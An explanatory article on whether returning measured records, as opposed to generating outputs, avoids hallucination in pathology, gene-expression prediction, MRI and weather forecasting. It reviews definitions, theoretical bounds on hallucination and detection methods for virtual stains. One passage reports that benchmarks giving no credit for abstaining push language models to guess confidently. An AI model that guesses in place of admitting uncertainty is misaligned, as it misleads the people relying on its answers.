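# Retrieved and generated outputs in high-stakes prediction: does returning measured examples avoid hallucination?

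## Returning a record and generating an output

A prediction system gives an answer about something that nobody has observed in a new case. The two basic kinds are retrieval systems and generative models. A retrieval system searches an archive of measured records and returns the one that most resembles the new case. A generative model computes a new output that resembles its training data. Researchers use both in pathology, radiology, genomics, chemistry and weather forecasting, and to predict how a patient's illness will develop.

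The choice matters because generative models sometimes hallucinate, which roughly means that they produce plausible but unsupported content. *Automated Histopathology Report Generation via Pyramidal Feature Extraction* (2026) describes hallucination in pathology reports as inventing features that the image does not contain, and warns that a single wrong word ("malignant" for "benign") has severe consequences. Some researchers prefer retrieval for this reason. A returned record came from an instrument or a clinic, so no model can have invented it, and a specialist can inspect it. This reasoning is attractive, but it depends on more than the record having been measured.

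### A patch of tissue without a gene profile

Hospital laboratories routinely cut tissue into thin slices and stain them with hematoxylin and eosin (H&E), two dyes that turn cell nuclei blue or purple and most of the rest pink. According to *Semi-Supervised Virtual Staining via Morphology Preservation and Histopathological Realism Constraints* (2026), such a slide mainly shows how the tissue is organised, what shape its cells are and what their nuclei look like. A laboratory needs a further stain with antibodies to see where a particular protein is, and a different kind of measurement to see which genes are active, meaning which genes the cells are copying into RNA.

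Spatial transcriptomics methods measure RNA at many small spots or cells across a tissue slice and image the same tissue, so each spot has a picture and a gene profile (a list of activity values, one per gene). *Spatially Resolved Gene Expression Prediction from H&E Histology Images* (Xie, Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes these methods as often slow, expensive and dependent on specialised equipment and expertise. The measured collections are still fairly small. The dataset in *A Large-Scale Benchmark of Cross-Modal Learning for Histology and Gene Expression* (2025) covers several organs and 54 donors.

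Xie and colleagues worked with four consecutive slices of human liver. Around each spot they cut out a patch, a small square of the image 224 by 224 pixels, or about 55 micrometres, on a side. They paired each patch with the spot's profile, its activity values for 3,467 genes. They held one slice back for testing. The 6,992 spots in the other three can serve as an archive, where each record is a patch and the profile an instrument measured at the same place.

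Suppose the query, the new case someone wants an answer for, is a patch of liver with only the H&E stain. A retrieval system looks for similar patches in the archive and returns the profiles stored with them. A generative model uses its trained parameters to compute 3,467 new numbers from the query patch. Both outputs have the same format, so a biologist could use either in the same analysis. But only the retrieved profiles were measured, each at a spot on a particular donor's liver.

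### How a system searches an archive

Comparing two patches pixel by pixel works badly because a small shift or a darker stain changes nearly every pixel even when the tissue is the same. Retrieval systems therefore use a neural network to turn each patch into an embedding, a list of often several hundred or a thousand numbers. If training has gone well, similar items have embeddings that lie close together. *On Image Search in Histopathology* (Tizhoosh and Pantanowitz, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which the system takes the embedding from a layer just before the network's output and ignores the output.

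A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For the embedding *q* of the query and the embedding *r* of a record,

cos(*q*, *r*) = (*q* · *r*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*r*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the query were (3, 4). A record at (6, 8) would score 1 and a record at (4, 3) would score 0.96, so the first would be the nearest neighbour. Straight-line distance reverses the order, because (6, 8) is 5 units away and (4, 3) only about 1.4. The designer therefore partly decides which record counts as "nearest" by choosing the measure, and Xie and colleagues use straight-line distance. The two measures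 give the same ranking if the system first scales every embedding to length one.

The search only requires scoring the records, sorting them and returning the top few. Much of the engineering deals with the size of the data. Tizhoosh and Pantanowitz consider a slide of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels, which holds 7.5 billion colour values. If a system keeps 100 representative patches of the slide and 1,024 numbers per patch, the index takes about 400 kilobytes, or about 12 kilobytes if each number is cut to a single bit. Matching whole slides also requires combining the distances between their patches. Lei, Esmaeilkhani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Validation of Whole-Slide Foundation Models for Image Retrieval in TCGA Data* how the search engine Yottixel does this. For each patch of one slide, it finds the distance to the closest patch in the other, and it uses the median of these minimum distances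 as the distance between the slides.

The quality of an archive depends on more than its size. In *Foundation Models and Information Retrieval in Digital Pathology*, Tizhoosh (2024) uses "atlas" to mean an indexed collection of patient data chosen to represent the diversity of a disease. A patient's entry may also include an outcome, such as a diagnosis or a successful treatment.

### How generative models compute an output

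A generative adversarial network consists of two networks with opposed training goals. The generator turns an input into a sample, for example an H&E image into an image of the same tissue with an antibody stain. The discriminator receives either a real sample or a generated one and outputs the probability that it is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate the two, and adjusts the generator to raise the probability that the discriminator assigns to its samples. *Leveraging Adversarial Learning for Pathological Fidelity in Virtual Staining* (2025) describes this architecture as the basis of most work on virtual staining, which computes a stain that no laboratory applied. This training pushes the generator towards output that looks like real data, but a realistic stain can still be wrong for the tissue in question. *Semi-Supervised Virtual Staining* warns that matching the overall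 distribution of real images does not determine which stain belongs where. Paired images of the same tissue under both stains help, but they are hard to get, and the result for an unpaired input cannot be checked against a measured image.

Diffusion models start from noise. During training, the developers take a real profile *x*₀ and mix in random noise *ε* in growing amounts, so that at step *t*

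*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · *ε*

where *a*ₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. A network receives the noisy version and predicts the noise in it. To generate, the system draws pure noise and runs the process backwards, removing a little of the predicted noise at each step until a clean profile remains. A conditional model also feeds the query to the network, which steers the steps towards profiles that go with that patch. *Diffusion Generative Modeling for Spatially Resolved Gene Expression Inference from Histology Images* (2025) introduced Stem, a model that does this for gene activity and H&E images. *FLAG* (2026) credits diffusion models with capturing rich correlations across many dimensions, which in this setting means genes that rise and fall together. A fresh draw of noise can give a different profile for the same patch.

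Language models write in small units called tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given everything so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The system picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text with tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, given some context *c*, is then the product

P(*w*₁ | *c*) · P(*w*₂ | *w*₁, *c*) · … · P(*w*ₙ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁, *c*)

Such a model can write a caption for a slide because its context can include an image. The method can also generate things other than words. *Path2ST* (Liu, 2026) treats predicting a gene profile from a tissue image as translation between two languages, and generates the profile piece by piece, from coarse to fine.

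None of these procedures has to look up a stored measurement. Tizhoosh and Pantanowitz compare a conventional search engine to a hard lookup table and a neural network to a soft one, in which the information is spread across the network's weights. Generated images can be very convincing. In *Semantic and Visual Crop-Guided Diffusion Models for Heterogeneous Tissue Synthesis in Histopathology* (2025), experts correctly distinguished real tissue patches from synthetic ones about half the time, as they would by guessing. In a set of 40 prostate samples, half of them synthetic, the synthetic ones received a higher average score for image quality (4.25 against 3.90). These samples are small, but they suggest that a patch's appearance is a poor guide to whether it came from real tissue.

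Generation does have the advantage of working without a matching record. *Histopathology-centered Computational Evolution of Spatial Omics* (2026) reviews models that infer molecular measurements from H&E images, including one that predicts the location of 40 proteins, and suggests that such models could lower clinical costs. Generated data can also supplement scarce measurements during training. In *Central-to-Local Adaptive Generative Diffusion Framework for Improving Gene Expression Prediction* (2026), adding ten synthetic samples per real one lowered a gene expression predictor's mean error on a bowel dataset from 0.41 to 0.35.

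### Four designs, ordered by distance from measurement

Many systems mix retrieval and generation. It helps to order them by how far the output the user sees is from an instrument's measurement.

In verbatim return, the system shows a retrieved record unaltered, together with its source. For the liver patch, the biologist would see the archive patch, its measured profile, and the donor and slice it came from. A neural network computes the embeddings, so it affects which record appears, but it cannot change the values in that record. Microsoft describes a pathology workflow of this type, which embeds slides, builds an index and returns the most similar slides in seconds. Analogue forecasting is an older version, used for weather. The forecaster searches the historical record for the past state most like today's and uses what happened next as the forecast. *Analog Forecasting with Dynamics-Adapted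 Kernels* (Zhao and Giannakis, 2014) traces the method to Edward Lorenz in 1969.

A system can also combine several records. Given *k* neighbours with measured profiles *y*₁ to *y*ₖ, it outputs

*ŷ* = *w*₁*y*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*y*ₖ

with weights that usually add up to one. Xie and colleagues predict gene activity in this way, and Zhao and Giannakis replace the single analogue with a weighted ensemble. Every ingredient is a measurement, but the result generally is not. If three neighbours show 2, 3 and 10 units of activity for some gene, equal weights give 5, a value that none of them has.

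A system moves further from returning a record when a language model writes text from the records it retrieves, a form of retrieval-augmented generation. *Retrieval-Guided Generation for Safer Histopathology Image Captioning* (Hoq, Uegami and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built on 7,563 pathology images with expert captions from textbooks and articles. The system embeds the query image, finds the three images with the highest cosine similarity, and has a language model condense their captions into one. The model is meant only to summarise what the experts wrote, but the resulting caption is new text that no expert wrote about any image.

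Generation without retrieval is at the far end of the range. Hoq and colleagues use one such model, MedGemma, as their point of comparison. It captions an image directly, and Stem is a counterpart for gene profiles. These models were trained on measured data, but nobody can trace a given output to a particular measurement. The output therefore has no provenance, which is a documented link to the specimen, place and time of a measurement.

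### The argument for retrieval

In pathology, much of the case for retrieval comes from Hamid Tizhoosh's group at the Mayo Clinic. According to Tizhoosh's Mayo Clinic profile, the aim is to learn about a new patient's diagnosis and prognosis by finding similar patients whom doctors have already diagnosed and treated. Tizhoosh's 2024 article compares search with foundation models, which are very large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. With search, pathologists are persuaded by evidence from past cases with an established diagnosis, rather than by a foundation model's "knowledgeable conversations". Search also makes the source of an answer visible and needs smaller models and less computing power. A hospital can easily add or delete a case, whereas a foundation model may need expensive retraining. Tizhoosh and Pantanowitz write that generation is "undesired in medicine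 when it degenerates into hallucinations".

Hoq and colleagues extend the argument to text. They argue that in pathology a plausible but unsupported statement can do more harm than a vague one, and that an auditor can trace a caption to its sources if it is assembled from experts' captions.

Analogue forecasters started from a different concern, the errors in numerical weather models. These models have to approximate processes that they cannot resolve, such as tropical convection, and the approximations cause errors. A forecast by analogue uses no equations for the atmosphere. It returns what followed a past state under the real physics. Zhao and Giannakis therefore write that, if the historical record comes from nature, the method avoids the dynamical errors of parametric models "essentially by construction".

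These proponents are more careful than a slogan would be. Tizhoosh wants search and generative models to work together. Zhao and Giannakis point out that methods of this type need plentiful samples, and Lei and colleagues, who belong to Tizhoosh's laboratory, report accuracy of only about 68% for the best retrieval model they tested. But the reasons they give can be put together into an argument for a much stronger claim, and it needs five premises:

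1. Someone measured each returned item, and the item comes from its stated source.
2. Similarity to the query means that the same answer holds for the query.
3. The archive contains a close enough record.
4. The item reaches the user unaltered.
5. The user can tell whether the item applies to the case at hand.

Therefore, no hallucination reaches a decision.

If someone measured the retrieved item and the system returns it unaltered, it cannot be a fabrication, meaning output that looks like an observation but corresponds to no measurement. The biologist with the liver patch can be sure that the 3,467 numbers on the screen came from one spot in one donor's tissue. But the query patch comes from somebody else. The numbers apply to it only if the archive holds a similar patch and patches that look alike also have similar gene expression. Otherwise, the user may receive a mismatch, meaning content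 that is true of a real record but false of the query.

Nobody in this literature claims that the archive always holds a close record, or that a similar record always has the right answer for the query. Retrieval therefore relies a good deal on the user to catch errors, since the user can compare the returned patch with the query and reject it. Microsoft appeals to this when it promises "evidence clinicians can directly review".

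As stated, the argument applies only to systems that return records verbatim. Taking a weighted average of profiles or summarizing captions changes the records, so extending the conclusion to those designs requires showing separately that the averaging or summarizing introduces nothing false.

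## What counts as a hallucination and how generators produce it

Whether retrieval keeps hallucinations from reaching a decision depends on what counts as a hallucination, and researchers disagree about that. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, start from a dictionary definition that covers any plausible response from an AI system that is "false or misleading". A genuine record can also mislead, so under this definition retrieval could still produce hallucinations. Most technical papers use a narrower definition.

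### Three definitions

Some studies compare the output with the material the model was given. By this standard, a summary contains a hallucination if it adds a fact missing from the source document. Kalai and Vempala call this closed-domain hallucination and see no clear statistical reason why it must happen, since anyone who can detect the added fact by comparing the two texts can also filter it out. Outputs that contradict the input also count as hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1.

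Other studies check the output against facts about the world. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, whatever the input contained. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) reserves the word for plausible but false text with no clear origin. This excludes falsehoods that a model copied from its training data, such as the claim that the Earth is flat.

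These definitions can disagree. If a model is given a slide of lung tissue and writes that the patient has two children, the claim may be true even though nothing in the slide supports it. A summary can also repeat a wrong diagnosis that its input, a hospital record, does support.

It is natural to judge a generated medical image against the specimen. *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides virtual staining errors into two kinds. An expert would normally spot unrealistic hallucinations, which include blurred, folded or wrongly coloured areas. Realistic hallucinations look like well-stained tissue but do not match the specimen. For example, the image may show tumour cells in a benign section, or dividing cells that make a tumour look more aggressive than it is.

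This definition is clear in principle, but hallucination is hard to measure. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Virtual Histology with Neural Precursors*, Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava (2024) call a virtual stain a hallucination if it "conflicts" with the real stain of the same tissue, and admit that this is ill-defined. They measure the conflict with three common image-similarity scores, which rank the images in only roughly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). So even when the real stain is available, the choice of score affects which images count as the worst hallucinations.

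### A real tumour patch for a benign specimen

Suppose a pathologist submits a patch from a benign biopsy, and the search system returns a tumour patch as its nearest neighbour. The returned patch is genuine and its stored diagnosis is correct for the patient it came from, so nothing has been fabricated. But it shows tumour cells that the biopsy does not contain, which is almost exactly the example Huang and colleagues give of a dangerous realistic hallucination. If the pathologist relies on it, the patient gets the same wrong diagnosis whether the patch was retrieved or generated.

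The one real difference is that a virtual stain is presented as a picture of the specimen being examined, while a returned record with its source attached is presented as a picture of someone else's. The pathologist therefore has a reason to ask whether the record applies. How well people who read similar images act on that reason is an empirical question.

A third error, besides fabrication and mismatch, is omission, where the output leaves out relevant information. Retrieval systems and generators can both do this, and several of the "hallucinations" that Huang and colleagues illustrate are omissions, such as kidney images in which some cell nuclei have disappeared.

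| Error | In a generated output | In a record returned verbatim |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The model draws a nucleus where the tissue has none | Impossible if the record is authentic |
| Mismatch | The model reproduces a memorised training image that does not fit the query | The system returns a tumour patch for a benign biopsy |
| Omission | The model leaves out immune cells that are in the tissue | The returned patch lacks a feature that the query tissue has |

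The argument for retrieval is strongest when "hallucination" means fabrication, because it then needs only authenticity and verbatim return (premises 1 and 4). But people who worry about hallucination in a hospital mostly worry about wrong decisions. Showing that retrieval avoids fabrication doesn't establish that it avoids wrong decisions, because that conclusion also depends on the premises about similarity, the archive and the user.

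### When the input leaves the answer open

Fabrication often begins with an input that does not contain enough information. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is a clean example because the mathematics is simple. A scanner does not record an image directly. It measures the image's spatial frequencies, from broad variations in brightness to fine detail, and this takes a long time. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, write the process as

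*y* = *Ax* + *n*

where *x* is the image, *A* describes what the scanner measures, *n* is noise and *y* is the data. To shorten the scan, operators skip some of the frequencies. Then there are usually patterns *v* with *Av* = 0, which the scanner cannot see. Since *A*(*x* + *v*) = *Ax*, anyone can add such a pattern to an image, or remove it, without changing the predicted data at all.

Take an image of two pixels, and suppose the scanner records only their sum, which is 10. The images (5, 5), (10, 0) and (2, 8) all fit perfectly. Something other than the data has to choose between them. Reconstruction methods typically look for the image that minimises

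‖*Ax* − *y*‖² + *λR*(*x*)

The first term penalises disagreement with the measurements. The second is the prior, which penalises images that look unlikely, and *λ* sets its weight. With a simple prior that favours small pixel values, the reconstruction is roughly (5, 5). If the true values were (10, 0), a bright spot next to a dark one, the reconstruction has removed the bright spot. A different prior could create a spot in uniform tissue.

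Older methods use hand-written priors, such as the assumption that an image can be described by a few simple waves. Neural networks learn their priors from earlier scans, which usually gives much better images. According to Heckel and colleagues, many of the best networks alternate between a step that removes noise and artefacts and a step that pulls the image back towards the measurements. The second step can correct errors in the part of the image that the scanner measured, but not in *v*, which the network fills in with what earlier patients' scans make likely.

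Virtual staining has the same difficulty, though without such an explicit equation. Oh and colleagues point out that a noisy or low-resolution source image may be compatible with several different stains, so a plausible translation can still differ from the real stain. Their source images came from a laser technique that measures unstained prostate tissue in four channels. Using only two of the channels made the virtual stains less similar to the real ones.

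Diffusion models can also produce values that fall between separate groups of training data. Suppose some feature takes only the values −1 and +1 in the training data, equally often, because cells either have it or lack it. Under the noising formula for diffusion models given earlier, the best estimate of the clean value, given the noisy value *x*ₜ, is

tanh( √*a*ₜ · *x*ₜ / (1 − *a*ₜ) )

Late in generation, when *a*ₜ is about 0.99, this function jumps from nearly −1 to nearly +1 around zero, with a slope of about 100. Neural networks tend to smooth out such jumps. At *x*ₜ = 0.02, the exact formula gives 0.96, close to a value in the training data. A network that learned a slope of 10 would give 0.20, and the sampler would move towards a value that no training example has. In an image, this might produce a cell that combines features of two cell types. The error only affects samples that pass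 close to zero, so how often it happens depends on the model and the data.

### Training for realism and for guessing

Ambiguity in the input would matter less if the output showed it, but training often discourages this. Huang and colleagues trained their staining generator on a loss with four terms. Two compare the virtual stain with the real stain of the same tissue, one discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and one rewards the generator when the discriminator classifies its image as real. When the input leaves it unclear whether a nucleus is present, the comparison terms alone tend to favour a faint one. The discriminator can recognise faint nuclei as artificial, so its term pushes the generator to draw either a crisp nucleus or none. The resulting image looks better, but the viewer can no longer see that the input was ambiguous.

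Many developers have no paired images of the same tissue, so they can't use the comparison terms in this form. In *Towards Reliable AI-Based Histological Staining*, Siddiqui, Friebel and colleagues (2026) show how far realism and accuracy can diverge in this setting. They trained six types of model to turn H&E images of mouse liver into images of Sirius Red, a stain that marks collagen. Pathologists use the share of tissue that is collagen to measure scarring. Two versions of one model, CycleGAN, had nearly the same score for structural similarity to the real stain (0.334 and 0.342, higher being better). But the version with the slightly better score got the collagen share wrong by 8.5 percentage points on average, and the other by only 0.8. Choosing between them by that score would therefore have meant picking the less accurate one, though the test set had just five animals, so the exact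 ratio between the errors means little.

Oh and colleagues add that many models can fit the same training data equally well, particularly when the data are scarce or unpaired. Training produces one of these models, which may not be the one that matches the tissue.

Language models have an additional incentive, according to Kalai and colleagues, because the usual tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so developers who optimise for these scores get models that guess. The authors propose to tell the model a confidence threshold *t* and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With probability *p* of being right, the expected score of answering is

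*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive exactly when *p* > *t*. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and guessing at 10% becomes a very bad idea.

### Why calibrated language models hallucinate

Better scoring can reduce guessing, but Kalai and Vempala proved that some hallucination follows from calibration, a property of good prediction. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. A language model is calibrated, in their sense, if the statements it produces with a given probability have, on average, a frequency in real text equal to that probability.

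The theorem is about arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Their example is a post about what someone ate for lunch, where and why. Let *M* be the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training documents *n* (each document contains at most one fact). In the simplest version, with at least 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

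The last two terms are tiny if falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and the training set is large, so a well-calibrated model hallucinates at a rate of at least about *M*.

According to the Good–Turing estimate, if half of the facts in a large sample occurred only once, roughly half of the next facts encountered will be new. A calibrated model therefore has to reserve about that much probability for statements absent from its training data. Nearly all of those statements are false, and the training data don't show which ones are true, so nearly all of the reserved probability goes to falsehoods. For example, if half of the lunch posts occur once, a calibrated model will make up about half of the lunches it writes about.

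The proof needs several assumptions:

- The training documents are independent samples from a world that does not change, and everything in them is true.
- There are far more plausible falsehoods than facts.
- After training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true (the paper also has a weaker version of this).
- The model writes without a prompt.

Several of these assumptions make hallucination less likely, since false training data or strange prompts should only increase it. The third assumption matters most for applying the result elsewhere. It does not hold for arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. The bound is also very low for facts that occur many times, such as the titles of well-known articles, so the theorem does not explain why models invent references.

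Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to prompts and to models that can say "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data occur once, we should expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. They argue that hallucination is still not inevitable, because a system could answer from a database of questions and answers plus a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. That system would not hallucinate, but it would not be calibrated. Training after the initial stage can also reduce hallucination while worsening calibration, and Kalai and Vempala cite GPT-4 as an example.

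Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that calibration is not really the crucial property. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. Call this rate *I*, let *K* be the largest possible number of facts and *U* the number of possible statements that the model has not seen. Under the assumptions that facts are rare and that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

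hallucination rate ≥ *I* · (1 − *K*/(*δU*))

If there are a thousand unseen statements for every fact, and *δ* is 0.05, the bracket is 0.98. A model that produces new statements 10% of the time then hallucinates at least 9.8% of the time. The bound does not weaken as the training set grows, so more data alone does not help a model that keeps producing new statements. In this framework, a model can avoid hallucination completely only by never going beyond its training data.

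What this implies for tissue is less clear. A cell's shape and surroundings carry some information about where a protein is, so the protein's position is not arbitrary in the way a lunch is. If a generator has learned this information, its new outputs can be correct much more often than the theorem allows. The theorem seems most relevant to details that the input doesn't determine. It is also about statements, so applying it to images is only an analogy.

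### Avoiding errors by saying less

A second group of theorems concerns how much an algorithm must give up to avoid false outputs. The target is an unknown "language", an infinite set of valid strings, and any output outside it counts as a hallucination. The algorithm receives a list of candidate languages and a growing set of valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues call it consistent if, with enough examples, all its outputs are valid and new. It has breadth if it can eventually produce every valid string not among its examples.

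An example with integers shows why it is hard for an algorithm to avoid hallucination and still cover all the valid strings. Suppose the valid strings are either all integers or all integers from some starting point upwards, and the lowest example so far is −7. An algorithm that outputs only unseen integers above −7 is certain to produce valid ones, but it misses any valid integers below the lowest example it has seen. An algorithm that outputs −8 hallucinates if the language starts at −7. Another example may show that −8 is valid, but the same doubt then applies to lower integers, because no finite list of valid examples can show that the language has no lower limit.

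Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if no algorithm can eventually identify the right language in a collection from valid examples alone, then no algorithm in a very broad class can be both consistent and broad for that collection. Most interesting collections of languages cannot be identified this way, and the class includes every model that generates text one token at a time. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had shown earlier that consistency without breadth is always possible for a countable list of candidate languages.

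The impossibility result has two important qualifications. First, full breadth is a severe demand, since it requires every valid string. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, prove that an algorithm can stay valid and still cover a positive share of the language. In the integer example, the cautious algorithm covers about half of all integers, which may be plenty. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that for every combination of coverage and hallucination rate, some collection of languages allows that combination but nothing stricter. Second, the impossibility depends on seeing only valid examples. If the algorithm also sees invalid ones, consistency and breadth are compatible for any countable collection. Kalavasis and colleagues take this to suggest that feedback on wrong outputs could be crucial. The theorems also assume unlimited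 data and mostly ignore computing time.

A system that only repeats its training records sits at one end of this trade-off, with zero fabrication and zero breadth. Its innovation rate is zero, so it cannot hallucinate in Das and Srivastava's sense. Kalai and colleagues make the same observation about a model that recites random passages from an error-free training set, and about one that always says "I don't know". Neither makes errors, and neither is much use. (Kalavasis and colleagues count a repeated training string as a failure, because they want new strings, but their main results do not depend on this.)

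This argument for the safety of retrieval applies only when the system receives no query. When there is a query, an output is valid only if it is right for that query. Suppose a user asks an archive of correct birthdays for the birthday of someone who is not in it, and the system returns the birthday of the person with the most similar name. The record is genuine, but the answer is wrong about 364 times out of 365. In the version of the theory with prompts, this is an error. Retrieval has replaced a fabrication with a mismatch, which only a close enough record or a refusal to answer would have prevented.

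### AQuA and virtual staining

Virtual staining is a useful example of fabrication because researchers can check the generated image by staining the tissue afterwards. Huang and colleagues built a detector called AQuA to find such fabrications. They photographed the faint light that unstained slices of kidney and lung give off under a fluorescence microscope. Then they stained the same slices with H&E, photographed them again, and aligned the two images pixel by pixel. They used these pairs to train a generator to turn the fluorescence image into an H&E image, and a second network to do the reverse.

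AQuA uses both networks in a cycle. It takes a virtual H&E image, computes the fluorescence image that should match it, turns that back into H&E, and repeats. For kidney it used a sequence of five pairs of images. Small errors accumulate and become easier to detect. A standard image-recognition network extracts features from the whole sequence, and a group of classifiers votes on whether the first virtual image is acceptable. AQuA never needs the real stain.

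On kidney tissue, AQuA classified 99.8% of the test images correctly and caught 99.8% of the bad ones. The paper's results section gives the size of the test set as about 2,100 images, but the methods section gives it as 988, from three patients, and lists about 2,100 as the size of the training and validation set. On lung tissue, AQuA was correct on 97.8% of 2,412 images, all from a single patient. Simpler measures, such as the average pixel difference from the real stain, could not separate good images from bad ones, even though they had the real stain for comparison.

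The researchers also gave three pathologists 200 virtual images from each organ, half of them bad, without showing them the real stains. The pathologists rated the staining quality and passed or failed each image. The comparison with AQuA includes only images on which all three agreed. For kidney, that left 127 images, and AQuA accepted all 66 from good models and rejected all 61 from bad ones. The pathologists agreed with AQuA on 98.5% of the good images, but they passed some of the bad ones, including kidney images with missing nuclei. The lung results were similar.

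In one case, a biopsy from a lung transplant patient contained many immune cells, a sign that the body was rejecting the organ. One bad model produced a clean-looking image in which many of these cells were missing. According to the paper, a pathologist could have read that image as "non-rejection". The pathologists' mistakes are understandable because they had to judge whether an image looked well stained, and these images did. Even careful inspection of the output can miss errors that can be found only by comparing the output with the specimen.

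AQuA's own accuracy is harder to interpret because its bad images came from deliberately undertrained models, which no hospital would use. The researchers saved copies of their generator throughout training. They labelled late copies with low error "good" and early copies with high error "poor", and left out those in between. Each image took the label of the model that made it. Oh and colleagues criticised this design in an early version of the study, pointing out that well-trained models hallucinate too. In AQuA's test set, a hallucination by a good model would count as acceptable.

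So the 99.8% measures how well AQuA distinguishes the output of finished models from that of unfinished ones. AQuA may do so partly by recognising a general style. Consistent with this, its average score over two random images was enough to separate five good lung models from five poor ones. But AQuA also rejected every image from an overfitted kidney model, a type of failure that looks quite different and was not in its training data, so it has clearly learned something more general than one style of error. However, an overfitted model's output is also bad throughout. Finding an occasional false nucleus in a good model's output is harder, and the study does not report how often AQuA would do so.

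### Measuring uncertainty in virtual stains

Later studies try to give a warning for each image or part of an image. Ounissi, Sarbout and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable, trustworthy generative model for virtual multi-staining from H&E whole slide images*, generate eight stains from one H&E slide and reuse the discriminators from training to produce heatmaps that show pathologists where a virtual stain looks unlike a real one. This should help with unrealistic errors but is unlikely to help much with realistic ones, since this kind of discriminator judges whether an image resembles real stains in general. Oh and colleagues note that such comparisons cannot detect a hallucination that looks exactly like real tissue.

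Their own detector instead relies on retrieval. They collect examples for which the virtual stain closely matched the real one. For a new image, they take the embedding from inside the staining model and measure its distance to the nearest of these examples. A large distance means low confidence. The search takes less than a millisecond for 100 patches. They also found that the models with the fewest hallucinations were not necessarily the ones whose hallucinations were easiest to detect, so a low error rate could give a false sense of security.

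Siddiqui and colleagues used disagreement between models to flag likely errors. They trained the best version of each of their six model types ten times from different random starting points, then measured how much the ten outputs differed at each pixel. If the input and training data determine the output, the ten should agree. For the five types based on adversarial training, disagreement correlated moderately with error (0.50 to 0.66). However, the test measured error by comparing a model's input with its reconstruction after translation to the other stain and back, not by comparing the generated stain with the real one.

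The sixth type was a diffusion model. Its ten versions typically disagreed less than those of the other types, with a median disagreement of about 23, against 38 to 41. Yet of the six types, it had the largest error in the collagen share, about 5 percentage points, and its disagreement had almost no correlation with the reconstruction error (−0.03). The ranking of the models is uncertain because there were only five test animals. But the result illustrates a general weakness of the method, since ten models with the same training data and design can all make the same mistake.

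## What retrieval guarantees about where an output came from

A system that returns records verbatim cannot invent one, because it only chooses among records that already exist. Let *A* be the archive and *f*(*q*) the record that the system returns for a query *q*. The designer builds the system so that

*f*(*q*) ∈ *A* for every *q*

If every record in *A* is a measurement, then every output is a measurement. (Averaging several records gives this up, since the average is usually not in *A*.)

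No generator comes with a guarantee like this. It needs no test set and does not depend on the quality of the embeddings. It also holds for unusual queries, but only because it does not require the output to be relevant to the query. A system that returned the same liver patch every time would satisfy it, and so would one that returned a patch of real human tissue for a photograph of a dog.

The guarantee also depends on the "if". A record is a file, and the file shows what an instrument measured in a particular specimen only under four conditions:

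- Nobody has put generated items into the archive.
- The record is linked to the right specimen and to the right place in it.
- The labels stored with the record are true of that record.
- Nobody has changed the values since the measurement without saying so.

All four can fail in real archives, and some fail quite often. Even when they all hold, the instrument may have measured the value incorrectly.

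### Generated items in the archive

One way to keep generated images out is to examine the pixels of every incoming image. Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026) tested this on chest X-rays in *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*. They used MedGemma to check automatically whether each image was technically adequate, and a classifier to check whether it was real. They trained the classifier on 1,500 real X-rays from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection and 1,500 generated ones, and set its threshold to wrongly flag about 5% of real NIH images.

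The classifier caught 4,677 of 5,000 images from a generator that it had not seen in training. Of the 323 it missed, 152 also passed the quality check, so about 3% of the fakes would have entered the archive. The two checks together also rejected 29% of the genuine NIH X-rays, mostly for quality. The classifier did much worse on genuine X-rays from another source, the Open-I collection, where it flagged 568 of 957 (59%) as generated. The 5% limit on false alarms is statistically guaranteed only for images like those used to set it. Ordinary JPEG compression raised the false alarm rate on NIH images to 82%. The classifier had therefore probably learned, in part, to recognize NIH files rather than real X-rays.

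Honest labelling would help more. Hospitals store most scans in the DICOM format, and DICOM's *Add Synthetic Data Flag* (2024) introduced an optional field for marking a file's content as wholly or partly artificial. Without it, a generated X-ray can be hard to recognise even from its metadata, which may list a real scanner model and a tube voltage although no X-rays were involved. According to the proposal, the flag will not stop anyone who inserts synthetic images on purpose, because they would ignore it.

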